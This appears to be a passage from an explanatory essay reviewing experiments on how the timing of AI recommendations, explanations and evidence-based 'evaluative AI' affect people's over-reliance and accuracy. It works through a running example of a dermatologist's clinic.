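Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite effect on over-reliance. They asked 298 people online to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of the students. About half the participants answered before they saw the AI's prediction, and the rest answered only afterwards. About half of each group also saw an explanation listing the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction.

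Judging first raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by nearly 60%, both with and without explanations. People who judged first also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes for the whole study compared with 13.8.

The workflow had no overall effect on reported trust, but it changed the effect of explanations. Among people who judged before seeing the prediction, mean trust on a five-point scale was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the prediction immediately, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Two teams could therefore test the same explanation in different workflows and reach opposite conclusions about trust.

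Knowledge of the subject mattered in a similar way. People who said they knew enough about university studies reported more trust when they made their own judgment before seeing the prediction, while those who said they didn't know enough reported more trust when they saw it immediately. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the more knowledgeable participants may have seen the AI confirm their own reasoning. But knowledge had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI, and reported trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement with it.

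### Why the two studies disagree

The tasks probably explain part of the difference. The main ingredient of a meal is often visible in the photograph, and about half the people without AI identified it even in the meals that the AI got wrong. Someone who has already found it has a good reason to reject the AI's suggestion. A student's records don't show whether she will drop out, so a first answer is partly a guess, and people may give it up easily. The explanations could not help people spot the AI's errors either, because the researchers had chosen facts to fit each prediction, right or wrong.

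In the meal study, people who saw advice at once were only 8% accurate when the AI was wrong. They seem to have stopped looking at the meals, so forcing had a lot of inattention to correct. In the student study, people accepted about 73% of the AI's predictions, so they were not accepting everything. Spillner and colleagues think people became more open to the AI's answer after working hard on their own.

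The studies also differ in method. Buçinca and colleagues combined judging first with two other forcing designs, and the student study's result on over-reliance depends on only four wrong predictions. Other comparisons do not settle the matter. Spillner and colleagues had earlier described a large 2019 study by Green and Chen in which judging first improved the joint performance of people and AI.

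Making a judgement first does not guarantee that people will resist an AI's bad advice. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 participants answered questions about meals for people with diabetes before they saw an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers, or 46%. When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers, a slightly lower rate of 42%.

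Professionals may react differently. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared the two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who made a provisional decision first agreed with the AI less often and found its advice less useful. Disagreeing more often helps only if the advice they reject is mostly wrong. For the dermatologist, judging first might prevent a careless "melanoma" or make her cling to "basal cell carcinoma", and we can't tell which is more likely from the average result of either lay study.

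### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects to all systems that "recommend and defend". An explanation supporting a diagnosis of melanoma does little to help the dermatologist assess her own idea that the mark is basal cell carcinoma. If the software asks for her judgement first, it still defends only its own diagnosis afterwards. Miller proposes that the software should narrow down the possibilities and give evidence for and against any diagnosis she wants to consider, usually without recommending one.

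In Miller's example, the system narrows seven possible skin conditions to three. If the dermatologist selects basal cell carcinoma, the system shows her the evidence for it (the mark's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (the mark's asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour). She can then look at the evidence on melanoma and make the decision herself.

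The proposal rests on research showing that experts often use intuition to find a few likely answers and then test them. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best trainees committed early to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Miller therefore warns against designs that try to suppress experts' intuition.

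Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (share of cases with this diagnosis that have the feature / share of other cases that have it)

Suppose that 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 20% of other marks. Bleeding then has a weight of log 2, or about +0.7. If 10% of basal cell carcinomas and 40% of other marks have recently changed colour, a recent colour change has a weight of about −1.4. The two weights add up to about −0.7, so together the features halve the odds of basal cell carcinoma. Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent within each group. The totals make it fairly easy to work out which diagnosis the system would have recommended, so leaving out the recommendation does not remove its influence.

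### Tests of the proposal

Le and colleagues asked 302 lay people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of them. Some participants saw its prediction and the evidence for it, some saw that evidence without the prediction, and others saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
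|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

Evidence on every option greatly reduced over-reliance and took no longer. Participants also assigned probabilities that were closer to the truth. But they missed more of the AI's right answers than people who saw its predictions. If everyone who avoided a wrong answer had found the right one, showing all the evidence would still produce more correct decisions only when the AI was less than about 76% accurate:

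20.6 / (20.6 + 6.6) = 76%

That is the best case, because a person who avoids one wrong price may still choose another wrong one. A hospital with a much more accurate system might therefore make fewer correct decisions if it hides the system's recommendation. Evidence also misled people when it strongly favoured the wrong price for one house.

In a second experiment, described in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 lay people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. Participants who could open evidence for and against did not estimate significantly better than those with only a recommendation or no AI at all. They took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for participants who saw only the recommendation, and just 63% opened the evidence every time.

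Le and colleagues displayed some of the evidence from the start, whereas Kornowicz put it behind buttons. Kornowicz's experiment also included a group that saw a prediction without an explanation, which Le and colleagues' did not. That group had the best average score, though not significantly so. Four estimates per person also give a noisy measure of accuracy.

Studies of professionals offer stronger evidence of a better experience than of better results. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes a system for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Clinicians had felt that a system recommending the final diagnosis competed with them. When the designers instead used AI to suggest hypotheses and which data to gather, clinicians felt they were working with it as a team. But according to Mastrianni and colleagues, the researchers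 did not measure whether this changed anyone's decisions.

de Vries, Franke and Schrills, in *Can Less Be More?*, did measure decisions, with 11 physicians and 10 medical students who diagnosed and treated forearm fractures in children. They found no significant difference between physicians and students in the effect of replacing a single recommendation with feedback on their own hypotheses. The students seemed to do worse with the feedback when it was wrong, but this was a small sample and each person saw only a few cases.

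The trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues is larger, with 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers. They had limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked without AI, with a summary of the patient's information, or with the summary followed by a recommendation. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as without AI. The odds with the summary alone did not differ significantly from those in either of the other conditions.

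The recommendation cannot explain all of that improvement. It appeared only after the case description ended, and in about a third of decisions participants had moved on before seeing it. The final answers they chose before it could appear were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% at the same stage in cases with only a summary. When a correct recommendation appeared, participants changed 15 wrong answers to right ones and kept 51 wrong ones. Wrong recommendations led them to change only two answers to wrong ones, and they kept 29 right ones. A late recommendation seems to have been a fairly safe but weak check on participants' answers.

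Pilots also benefited from late recommendations. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied decisions about diverting a flight to another airport. Recommendation-centred support narrowed pilots' thinking and increased over-reliance, while continuous information helped them reason forward from the situation. Recommendations were still useful for confirming or challenging a choice the pilot already favoured.

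### Forty decisions a day

A sequence that suits one difficult diagnosis may be intolerable in a busy clinic. In the student study, judging first added about 10 seconds per case. If the dermatologist examines 40 marks a day, that would add almost 7 minutes to her day, and a 30-second wait before every output would add 20 minutes. She may object to the interruption even more than to the lost time. Mastrianni and colleagues mention ophthalmologists who disliked having to justify some of their decisions to a system because it added steps to their work.

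Judging first adds much less work if she already enters a diagnosis in the patient's record. The software can compare that entry with its own output and interrupt her only when they differ. Suppose she is right 85% of the time about whether a mark needs a biopsy, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about nine of the 40 marks, so she can skip the explanation for the other 31.

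In those disagreements, the AI will be right only about 61% of the time, so a persuasive explanation could do more harm than good, as in the loan experiment. Showing her evidence on both possibilities is better for these nine marks. About three times in a five-day week, she and the AI will make the same mistake and nothing will interrupt her. An alert when the AI is unsure could catch some of these errors, but not the ones it makes with high confidence.

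Some evidence supports selective timing. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested ways of using estimates of whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right in each case, including a workflow that changed with those estimates. These methods reduced people's over-trust without causing under-trust, and people and AI performed better together. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. But estimating in advance when an expert will be wrong requires a record of her past decisions, which a new system won't have.

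The extra time is easier to justify for rare, high-stakes decisions. If the mark were on the patient's eyelid, where surgery could damage the eye's sight, the dermatologist could record her own diagnosis, examine the evidence for and against each likely alternative, and then see the AI's recommendation. Miller intends hypothesis-driven support for decisions like this, where someone is accountable and has time to explore. The experiments tested only parts of this sequence, mostly on lay people, so a hospital should try it on old cases first. The sequence is less suited to emergencies, because the doctor may have to decide before the recommendation appears.

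For frequent decisions, the best default depends on whether the dermatologist or the AI is more accurate. If she is at least as accurate as the AI, the hospital should let her decide first and interrupt her only for disagreements and uncertain cases. If the AI is clearly more accurate, the hospital can reasonably show its output at once with a calibrated probability, especially when time is short. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which lay people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when advice came first. As part of its monitoring, the hospital would still ask for her answer first in occasional random cases, which would also show whether she can still work without the AI.
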